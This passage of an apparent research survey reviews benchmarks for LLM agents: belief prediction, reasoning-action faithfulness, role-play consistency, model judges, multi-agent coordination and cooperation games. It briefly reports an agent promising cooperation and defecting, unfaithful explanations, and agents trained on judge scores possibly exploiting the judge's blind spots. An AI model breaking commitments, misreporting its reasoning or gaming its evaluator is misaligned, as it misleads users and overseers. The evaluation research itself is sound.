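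Largely the same team has also tested whether ordinary language models can predict how a particular person's beliefs will change. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires from 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). Participants also said how their opinion would change under a new condition, for example if surveillance footage were kept for only two days. The models read a participant's interview and predicted that person's current beliefs and their beliefs under the new condition.

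| Source of the answers | Correct on current beliefs | Correct on changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves, 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best system on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The most common answer every time | 65.8% | 58.2% |

For changed beliefs, an answer counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. By this measure, GPT-5-mini did no better than guessing the most common answer, although its average error was much smaller. The first row is based on only 13 people.

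The models mostly failed to predict that an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49 percent of the time, but it predicted the direction of change with 89 percent accuracy. Longer interviews hardly improved the predictions.

In *HugAgent*, GPT-4o correctly predicted 63 percent of changed beliefs from the person's own interview on the same topic, but only 45 percent from that person's interview on another topic. It predicted 39 percent from someone else's interview on the same topic, about the same as from demographic details alone. Li and colleagues conclude that models match related statements within a topic and don't capture how a person thinks. They may be right, but people may also reason differently about different topics. The paper's human figures come from people repeating their own answers, so they don't show how well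 a human reader could predict someone's views on zoning from an interview about healthcare.

None of the models in this test used a belief graph to make its predictions. The interviewing chatbot kept one, but only to choose its follow-up questions. The results therefore don't show whether agents built on such graphs would predict people better.

### From reasoning to decision to action

An agent's explanation is faithful if it gives the reasoning that led to the decision. Researchers have reason to doubt that agents' explanations are faithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models swayed by an irrelevant cue did not mention the cue in their explanations.

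*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, June 2026) used poker to check separately whether an agent's decision follows from its stated reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. Poker suits this because part of the reasoning is arithmetic. A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 breaks even by winning 10/60 of the time, or 16.7 percent. Wang's prompt told agents to write down their estimated chance of winning, this break-even figure, a rule and a decision, and then act. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the break-even figure, raise if it was more than five percentage points above, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

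The agents' actions nearly always matched their stated decisions. When Wang read the decision from a labelled line, the mismatch was 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch was 26 percent for Haiku and 22 percent for Gemini. Most of this apparent mismatch came from the program misreading the text, often by picking up an action that the agent had considered and rejected.

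The low figures are also less surprising than they seem, because the agent writes the labelled decision in the same reply as the action, just before it. The figures don't measure whether an agent would keep a promise several rounds later.

The step from reasoning to decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 percent and the break-even figure at 16.7 percent. It repeated the rule, which clearly required a raise, but then only called because it considered the hand marginal. Wang found 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions (11 percent), and all but one were too cautious. DeepSeek made such errors in only 3 percent of its decisions. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its error rate from 13.9 to 6.8 percent.

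Wang describes this as agents breaking their own stated rule, but the prompt had dictated the rule word for word. The rule is also crude, so a player who sometimes overrides it isn't necessarily reasoning badly. It is hard to tell why the errors were one-sided without knowing how often the rule called for a raise, because an agent that should raise can only err by being too cautious. The study does show that an agent can calculate correctly in its explanation and still make a decision that doesn't follow from the calculation.

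### Scoring actions, reasoning and messages

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents do, think and say over a whole game. The benchmark has 24 games, from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to deceive or expose one another. Eleven models and 50 people took part. Fixed formulas score the actions, and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the stated reasons and the messages.

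In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and then defected. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Rounds | Behaviour | Self-interest in its reasoning | Strength of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 94 | 22 |

The behaviour score gives almost no warning that the agent will defect in the last round, but the other two scores do. Kimi's messages stayed friendly while its promises became vaguer. This may not be a fault in an agent meant to imitate a person, since most people defect in the last round too, but someone choosing an agent to negotiate with suppliers would want to know about it.

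Models trained to reason at length tended to score well for reasoning and badly for communication. On the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 for its reasoning and 58 for its messages. Game results alone would not show this gap, because such models still played fairly well.

Xie and colleagues measure consistency by the standard deviation of the three scores. In a simplified poker game, GPT-5 pro scored 88 for actions, 92 for reasoning and 60 for messages. The mean is 80, so the standard deviation is

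√((8² + 12² + 20²)/3) ≈ 14 points.

The paper reports that people are markedly more consistent than models, especially in the hardest games. The average scores for those games don't support this. People averaged 80.7, 77.5 and 84.7, while Claude Opus 4.5's averages were closer together, at 85.5, 84.7 and 86.8. People's scores were closer together than Claude's in the poker game but further apart in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

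A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't show whether a player did what it said it would do. Three similar grades mean only that the player did about equally well at acting, reasoning and communicating. Xie and colleagues separately compare promises with later actions, which seems the more useful test.

### Staying in character

An agent's actions can match its words even if its character changes within a conversation or between conversations.

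*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested the first of these by placing two characters in a situation and giving each a private goal. For example, one wanted at least 90 dollars for an antique chair and the other hoped to pay 80. The characters could talk, gesture or act for up to 20 turns. GPT-4 then scored each character's "believability", meaning how natural it was and how well it fitted its profile. Agents running on GPT-4 averaged 9.28 out of 10, and those on MPT-30b, a weaker open model, averaged 6.17. Weaker models often lost their persona or ignored what the other character had said.

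The high scores call for some caution. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 rated itself 9.25 for believability and rated people playing the same kind of roles 9.10 to 9.15. Yet GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn and people wrote 16.8, an obvious difference that the scores evidently did not reflect.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested consistency over time by linking 40 such conversations between the same two characters. When the prompt contained the full text of all earlier conversations, believability declined for every model tested, most steeply for GPT-4o. Agents took on the other character's personality or pursued a goal from an earlier scene. When a 200- to 300-word summary of each conversation replaced the full text, believability stayed close to the maximum throughout for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from how the program managed memory. Newer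 models may also handle long histories better.

Goel and Zhu then added five scenes that the agents could handle well only by using earlier events. The agents remained believable, but their success in reaching their goals fell sharply, while people's did not.

### How far can one model judge another?

Believability is one of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. To check GPT-4's scoring, Zhou and colleagues had people score 200 conversations on all seven and compared their average ratings with GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

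| Dimension | What it covers | Scale | Correlation, characters played by models | Correlation, characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the character got what it wanted | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances | Money and other material gains | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | Natural behaviour that fits the profile | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
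| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | New and important information gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | Private information given away | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not given |

GPT-4's ratings matched people's most closely on goals, which usually leave visible evidence, such as the price of a chair. They were much less reliable on believability, the dimension most relevant to consistency. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50).

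The correlation for secrets may be low partly because characters rarely gave them away. When nearly every score is 0, a few disagreements can sharply lower the correlation. But GPT-4 also tended to score secrets and social rules more leniently than people did, so it probably missed some violations, which is a serious weakness in a judge meant to detect harm.

A judge that is too generous throughout can also have a good correlation, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Goel and Zhu found that GPT-4 overrated believability, mostly late in the series, when the histories were long. They gave it a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or stalling, and deducted five points for each one it found, so two faults reduce any score to zero.

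One person then checked 800 of these verdicts and agreed with 671, or 84 percent. Of the 400 faults that GPT-4 had reported in this sample, the person rejected 72. Each rejected fault would have wrongly lowered a character's score by up to five points, so the checklist probably made some conversations look worse than they were.

More recent judges may do better. For M3-BENCH, Xie and colleagues had three experts annotate 200 games, and they report that the experts agreed strongly with Claude Opus 4.5. Most disagreements concerned borderline types of message, not deception, and using another model as judge gave the same main findings. Claude was also one of the eleven players, and the study found no statistically significant favouritism towards any company's models, though this doesn't rule out a small bias. Agreement depends on the question as well as the judge. In *The PIMMUR Principles*,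 2026 models checked other researchers' prompts for steering and agreed with people only moderately.

Errors in judging matter more once developers train agents on the scores, as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) did with GPT-4's ratings. An agent trained this way may learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks, which would raise the judge's scores without exposing the problem. *SOTOPIA-π* therefore also collected human ratings.

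Researchers also often choose what to score haphazardly. For *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of role-playing agents published from 2021 to 2024 and kept 122 of 1,676 papers. They found seven kinds of measure. One of these, internal consistency, is the fit between an agent's traits, its situation and its behaviour, and it was not among the three most common kinds in simulations of whole societies. They recommend choosing measures to suit the agent's attributes and the task, based on what earlier studies used most. This would make studies easier to compare, but a popular measure can still be a poor one. Li and Tao, for example, warn that an agent rated on interviews may score well by telling a good story even if its preferences are unstable.

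Where possible, it is safer to use measures that don't need a judge. A simple program can check Wang's labelled decisions and the final price in a SOTOPIA sale. Studies of believability will still need human raters, at least for a sample of conversations, because a simple program can't check it.

### People contradict themselves too

Perfect consistency would be a poor target for an agent meant to imitate a person, because people's own answers change. When the participants in *HugAgent* answered again after two weeks, about 15 percent of their answers about current beliefs differed from the ones they had first given.

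Li and colleagues accept that people often make up reasons after the fact, but argue that these reasons still draw on memories, values and ideas about cause and effect. They argue that a language model's reasons need not draw on any stable beliefs. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because researchers learn about people's underlying beliefs mostly by asking them to explain themselves.

A practical alternative is to measure how inconsistent people are and use that as the target. Matching the overall rate wouldn't be enough, because people may waver mainly on matters they care little about, while an agent that changed 15 percent of its answers at random would sometimes reverse its strongest views. A fair test would ask people and agents the same questions twice and compare which answers changed.

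Human inconsistency does not excuse inconsistency in an agent that acts on somebody's behalf. In a sample report from M3-BENCH, an agent wrote in round nine that it would keep cooperating to the end, then defected in round ten. Plenty of people would do the same, but if an agent broke that promise to a user's business partner, the user would have to deal with the consequences.

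## How is coordination on a shared task measured?

When a group of agents finishes a job, the result alone doesn't show that they coordinated. One capable agent may have done all the work. A group also calls the model more often than a single agent does, so it may succeed only because it had more attempts. To test for coordination, researchers track which agent did what, compare the group with a single agent given the same resources, and set tasks that no agent can do alone.

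### Credit for each agent

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) is an early suite of six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal: they write a research proposal, build something in Minecraft, find out why a database is failing, or write software. In the other two, Werewolf and bargaining, their goals conflict.

A language model follows each run and notes which milestones the group reaches and which agents contributed. An agent that contributed to n of the M milestones scores n/M, and the group's score is the average over its N agents:

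KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

Averaging the agents' individual scores hides how they divided the work. If one agent in a team of four reaches all eight milestones alone, the individual scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. If each agent instead contributes to two of the eight, every score is 0.25 and the average is the same. The average also falls as a team grows, unless more agents share in each milestone. This may entirely explain why the score dropped when Zhu and colleagues increased a research team from one agent to seven.

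Coordination is scored separately. A model judge reads the agents' plans and messages and rates planning and communication on a five-point scale. The coordination score is the average rating multiplied by 20. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only in Werewolf. They report that the largest gap in the communication ratings was 0.38 points, but their table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini.

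They also tried four ways of organising a team. In a star, one planner gives every agent its task. In a tree, a top planner directs other planners, who direct the workers. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next. In a graph, the agents talk to one another directly. For research proposals, the graph worked best and the tree worst.

Newer models have since replaced the five that Zhu and colleagues tested, but their results still show that coordination scores and task scores can diverge. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models (75) and the lowest task score (0.21 out of 100). With databases, the same model had the highest task score (53) and the lowest coordination score (37.7). Zhu and colleagues conclude that good coordination can't make up for a model's inability to do the task. It is also possible that the judge gave high coordination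 scores for good discussion, which a team can have without building anything.

### Would one agent have done as well?

A simple check is to give the same task to a single agent, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. In experiments in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five agents answered a question and then debated it. Over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent, and the most common of the five answers from before the debate 74.7 percent. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would miss that voting without debate was more accurate and took less computation.

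Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws a rule from such cases. If agents that don't communicate do at least as well with no more resources, communication brought no benefit. To show a benefit, a team has to beat agents that don't communicate and that use at least as many resources as it does. For K agents debating over T rounds, the number of separate answers that would cost as many tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r,

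where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. The second term is there because each agent has to read what the others wrote. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20, so the fair opponent is a vote among 20 answers instead of five. An audit of nine published studies found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, and in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single agent could answer repeatedly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports much the same for questions that require linking several facts: with equal budgets for reasoning, one agent matched or beat the teams.

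When every agent reads the same prompt, no message can add information about the answer, and talking is just one way of using more computation. Messages can add information when each agent holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. One or two tosses tell them nothing about the answer, so they have to pool all three. But agents with evidence to share don't always share it well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

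Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much models lose when they have to combine information by talking. They extended a design that Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had used with a maze in *The Collaboration Gap*. One agent sees the whole problem, while two copies of the same model see half each and have to talk. The loss is the solo score minus the pair's score. All 32 tasks are easy for an agent with full information, so a low pair score suggests that the conversation failed, not that the problem was too hard. Among eleven models, the weakest lost about half of their solo success, and even the strongest lost some. In failed conversations, agents often stated facts that neither could see, didn't ask for what they were missing, never put the two halves together, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructing agents to avoid these four faults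 recovered a substantial part of the loss.

Even a fair comparison of two team designs can pick up noise. When the agents' shared store contains nothing from a peer, they have nothing to coordinate with, so any difference between the designs is due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) therefore excludes those trials.

### Tasks that need several agents

Some of the work in the benchmark ALEM must be done jointly. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) place three agents (a forager, a miner and a warrior) in a survival game with nine levels and up to 10,000 steps. The agents gather food and materials, make tools, trade, build and fight. At each step, an agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses one action. It can also send a message to the others and write a private note to itself.

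Some of the trees, rocks, monsters and building sites require coordination, and the program reassigns these requirements in every episode so agents can't memorise them. A synchronous task needs two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In the hard version, an agent acting alone gets nothing, while in the soft version it can succeed alone but earns a bonus if others join in. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a few steps. Other dependencies last longer, as when one agent collects wood for a pickaxe that another will use much later.

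The parameter α controls how difficult coordination is without changing the map or the number of opportunities. At the easy setting (α = 0.3), the time limit for a handover is 9 to 17 steps, and an agent doing another role's job succeeds 70 percent of the time. At the hard setting (α = 0.9), the limit is 3 to 6 steps, the success rate is 10 percent, and more tasks need all three agents.

The scoring separates ordinary achievements, such as making a stone sword, from those that involve coordination. Each score is a percentage of the maximum reward in its category.

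| Team at the hard setting | Base tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained in this world for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

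The people played only 455 steps in their two hours, so their scores are more impressive than they look. GPT-5.4 ranks second among the language models on base tasks but falls behind much smaller models on coordination. It did cooperate in small ways, trading more than any other model, about 49 times per evaluation compared with 29 for Gemini. Tessera and colleagues tested no Claude models, and the GPT and Gemini models date from early 2026, so the scores don't measure how well the newest models coordinate.

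On average, the language models scored about 6 percent at every difficulty level. The trained agents did worse as coordination became harder, which suggests that the difficulty control works. Most language models apparently coordinate too little for the difficulty level to affect their scores.

To find out what coordination depends on, Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the set-up at the hard setting.

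| Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, base | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Messages matter most, and mainly for coordination. Gemini's messages settled when to act more often than Gemma's (36 percent against 22 percent), and synchronous tasks and handovers depend on this timing. Both models rarely asked questions, which appeared in fewer than 2 percent of messages. Notes seem to help only an agent that uses them to plan. Gemini often wrote down its next few moves, including what a teammate would need, whereas Gemma mostly noted its position and other things it would see again in the next step.

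Adding a strong model to a team didn't improve coordination either. Tessera and colleagues mixed three models in six teams, and each team coordinated worse than its members did, on average, when teamed with copies of themselves. Five of the six mixed teams did better on base tasks.

They also compared a team with a single agent. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8 percent of the base reward alone and 7.3 percent in the full game with teammates, which they take as evidence that coordination itself adds difficulty. Some of the drop may reflect how the agents spent their time. When the same team was given the rules and hints about joint tasks, its share of the base reward fell from 10.1 to 7.3 percent, while its share of the coordination reward rose from 0.7 to 8.8 percent. The agents evidently gave up some ordinary work to do joint work, a choice that a single agent doesn't face.

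### Equal scores, different teams

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed how to train groups of agents and audited the benchmarks for them. The audit has four parts:

- task success;
- parallelism efficiency, which covers how much time the team saves and how much of its members' activity is useful;
- collaboration quality, such as whether messages repeat one another and whether debates reach a resolution;
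- protocol overhead, which includes the cost of organising the team and the spread of errors through it.

Zhang considers a benchmark suitable for groups if it reports at least three of these four. Most of the benchmarks in the review reported only task success, and no open benchmark covered all four. MultiAgentBench covered the first and parts of the second and third.

An invented example shows why the other measures matter. Two teams, each with four agents, check 40 invoices per team, a job that would take one agent 80 minutes. In Team A, one agent checks nearly all the invoices while the others repeat its work and keep reporting to it. In Team B, each agent checks ten invoices.

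| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices checked correctly | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Time saved (80 minutes divided by the team's time) | 80/64 = 1.25 | 80/25 = 3.2 |
| Useful actions | 60 of 150 (40%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Repeated messages | 30 of 50 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Tokens spent on organising | 60,000 of 100,000 (60%) | 9,000 of 60,000 (15%) |
| Wrong invoices per original error | 4 | 1 |

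Team A and Team B each got four invoices wrong, but for different reasons. In Team A, one agent misread an exchange rate and passed it on, so correcting that one message would fix all four invoices. The agents in Team B made four unrelated mistakes.

For some of these measures, it isn't obvious whether a higher or lower value is better. Low overhead is desirable when the agents could have worked separately, but in ALEM, removing all messages lowered Gemini's coordination score by 70 percent. ALEM also separates joint tasks from ordinary ones, which none of the four parts does. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 897 tasks for agents that act in simulated rooms, also scores coordination separately from task success.

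### A separate ability or general capability?

Tessera and colleagues conclude from GPT-5.4's results that coordination is a bottleneck separate from what an agent can do alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found even less connection between individual ability and coordination in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping others. Groups of ten copies of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached 17 percent. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was only 0.16.

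Sun and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since more capable models generally lost less by working in pairs. However, the chart showing this sorts the models by average loss, which would make any set of results look orderly. Zhu and colleagues also thought that general ability mattered most.

The evidence that coordination is a separate ability is weaker than it first appears. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.78, so it is compatible with a strong positive or negative relationship. In ALEM, the case for separation depends heavily on GPT-5.4. The correlation between the 13 models' base and coordination scores at the hard setting is 0.71, but it rises to 0.94 when GPT-5.4 is excluded. Some of this correlation would be expected even if the abilities were separate, because both scores come from the same episodes and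 agents need tools for joint tasks too.

A low score can also reflect what agents choose to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in a mixed-motive game, such as those in the Concordia contest, an agent that fails to cooperate may be looking after its own interests. In a purely cooperative game, an agent has no selfish reason to hold back, so failure suggests that it is bad at coordinating, but its default behavior could also be the cause. GPT-5.4 may have concentrated on base tasks because they were easier to find, and the pairs in Sun and colleagues' study improved when the prompt told them to ask questions and check answers. If a few sentences of instruction can recover much of the loss, these benchmarks partly measure agents' default behavior. Running ALEM with instructions to put joint tasks first would show how much of GPT-5.4's gap comes from that behavior.

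## How is cooperation measured when interests partly conflict?

When interests partly conflict, a test of cooperation has to show whether an agent finds deals that benefit both sides and how it responds when a partner cheats. The best-known such test is the Concordia contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation ran in 2024 with Google DeepMind and three universities. The foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many kinds of partners and environments.

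The method came from Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *The Concordia Contest*, which proposes the new competition, builds on a Melting Pot contest held in 2023.

### Strangers, majorities and minorities

In Concordia, agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do. A program called the Game Master then determines what happens, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how Concordia was used to test cooperation.

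The organisers first separated the scenario, meaning the rules and setting, from the other players. The other players are agents that the organisers wrote to follow common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only if others do. Scenarios and players can thus be combined in different ways.

The organisers then placed each tested agent in two positions. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority and a few strangers join them, to test whether the copies keep cooperating around players who may not. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority and must work out the strangers' customs and fit in.

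Finally, they held back the scenarios that counted. Teams practised on public ones for two months, but the evaluation used 14 others, with new times, places, group sizes and players. The scenarios came in five types:

- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
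- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep influential villagers on their side.
- Workers whose boss has cut wages decide each day whether to strike.

The strike shows how interests can conflict within a group that shares a goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five workers each earn 10 a day for ten days. If at least four strike on the first day, the boss raises the wage to 15 for the other nine days.

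| Other workers on strike | Total pay for striking | Total pay for working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 135 | 100 |
| 4 | 135 | 145 |

A worker gains by striking only if exactly three others strike. Otherwise the strike fails or succeeds without that worker, who is better off earning a day's wage. An agent that wants the raise therefore has to persuade others to join and discourage them from dropping out. The boss pays for the raise, so this is cooperation among the workers, not among everyone in the scenario.

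The contest scored agents by their own returns. This measures cooperation because the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains. They also included some uncooperative groups to see whether agents would adapt.

### What the 2024 agents could do

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary of the event, reports that 15 submissions scored above the best baseline. Both figures can be right because 15 agents ranked above the rational agent, but most were too close to it for the difference to be clear.

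Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The effects of these labels are hard to separate because the organisers attached them to only five types of scenario. Persuasion, for example, applies to every type except haggling, so the agents' apparent weakness in persuasion could arise because haggling is easier for some other reason. Several teams reported much higher scores during practice than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios.

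Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the teams competed only on the code around it, such as memory and prompts. This stopped richer teams from buying a better model. It also means the scores are now dated, because they describe what a small model from 2024 could do. The method is less dated, and newer studies still test agents with unfamiliar partners.

### Who won?

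Raw scores were hard to compare because each scenario had its own random settings. The organisers therefore relied mainly on Elo, a rating system from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one agent will beat the other:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is a surprise. The leading entry was rated 1588 and the rational agent 1477. On the usual scale, a 111-point lead means winning about 65 percent of the time.

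Elo gives each agent a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It would rate all three about equally, although each reliably beats one of the others. Elo is also sensitive to noise when agents are closely matched, as most of these were. Smith and colleagues therefore added rankings based on voting rules, which treat the scenarios like voters and the agents like candidates. Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in a majority of comparisons and half a point for each tie. Ranked pairs accepts the clearest victories first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

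| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| Taehun Cha's agent | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In the final, these five and the rational agent played one another. Megamind fell from first place to last, behind even the baseline, though the voting rules ranked it fourth. Cha's agent, which looked for common ground while also considering its own profit, won under every rule. The change of opponents affected Megamind's rank more than the choice of ranking method did.

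### Newer models and the rules they play under

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in every combination of players across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told each agent to maximise its own points. When a game was played only once, the newer models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defecting followed the instruction to maximise points, so these results don't show that the newer models are bad at cooperating.

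Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. They also simulated what happens when people switch to the models that score higher. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved.

| Arrangement | How it works | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% | 2% |
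| Reputation | Partners change, but their past choices are visible | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | The same partners may meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Agents may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their choices | 80% | 100% |

All of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation in theory, but reputation worked poorly in practice. When agents were also shown the history of their partners' earlier partners, the gain fell to 23 percent. More information can also reduce cooperation when the partner stays the same. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it remembered one round and 25 percent when it remembered 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of how much it remembered.

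The averages also don't show which models gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on a scale where 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates, so other players must have received less than 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. They ranked the models using deviation ratings, a newer alternative to Elo for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

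### Paying when there is nothing to protect

Agents can look cooperative without responding to the situation at all. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p that all players lose their remaining units.

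If a group reaches the target through equal payments, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 but 4 when p is 0.9. Paying therefore leaves the group better off only when p is above one half.

The researchers first had six copies of each model play together at eleven levels of risk. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Paid per player when p = 0 | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
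|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini and Grok had the same success rate, but Grok's players kept paying after the target was secured and ended up with a quarter as much as Gemini's players. Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk.

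The prompt may explain part of this, since it told agents that the group "must" reach the target and gave them no goal of their own. Neutral wording made little difference. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, but they still paid about 20 at a risk of 0.1. Under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk (7.7) and its full share at high risk (20.1).

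Mixed groups had problems that did not appear in groups made up of copies of one model. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually skips the last payment, and players who pay exactly their share leave no reserve to cover it. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 and let them make up the rest.

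### A shared lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can restrain themselves. In its best-known scenario, they fish in a shared lake for up to twelve months and talk between catches. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a variant without talking, in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish and the remaining fish double after each month's catch, up to that limit. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5.

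If five agents each take 10 a month from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 grows back to 100, so they can catch 600 over the year. If they each take 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third, having caught 160 in all.

GovSim measures how long the resource lasts, how often it survives to the end, the total catch, how unequally the agents share the catch and how often they take too much. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same five measures. In the original study, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and extends the design by giving one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool.

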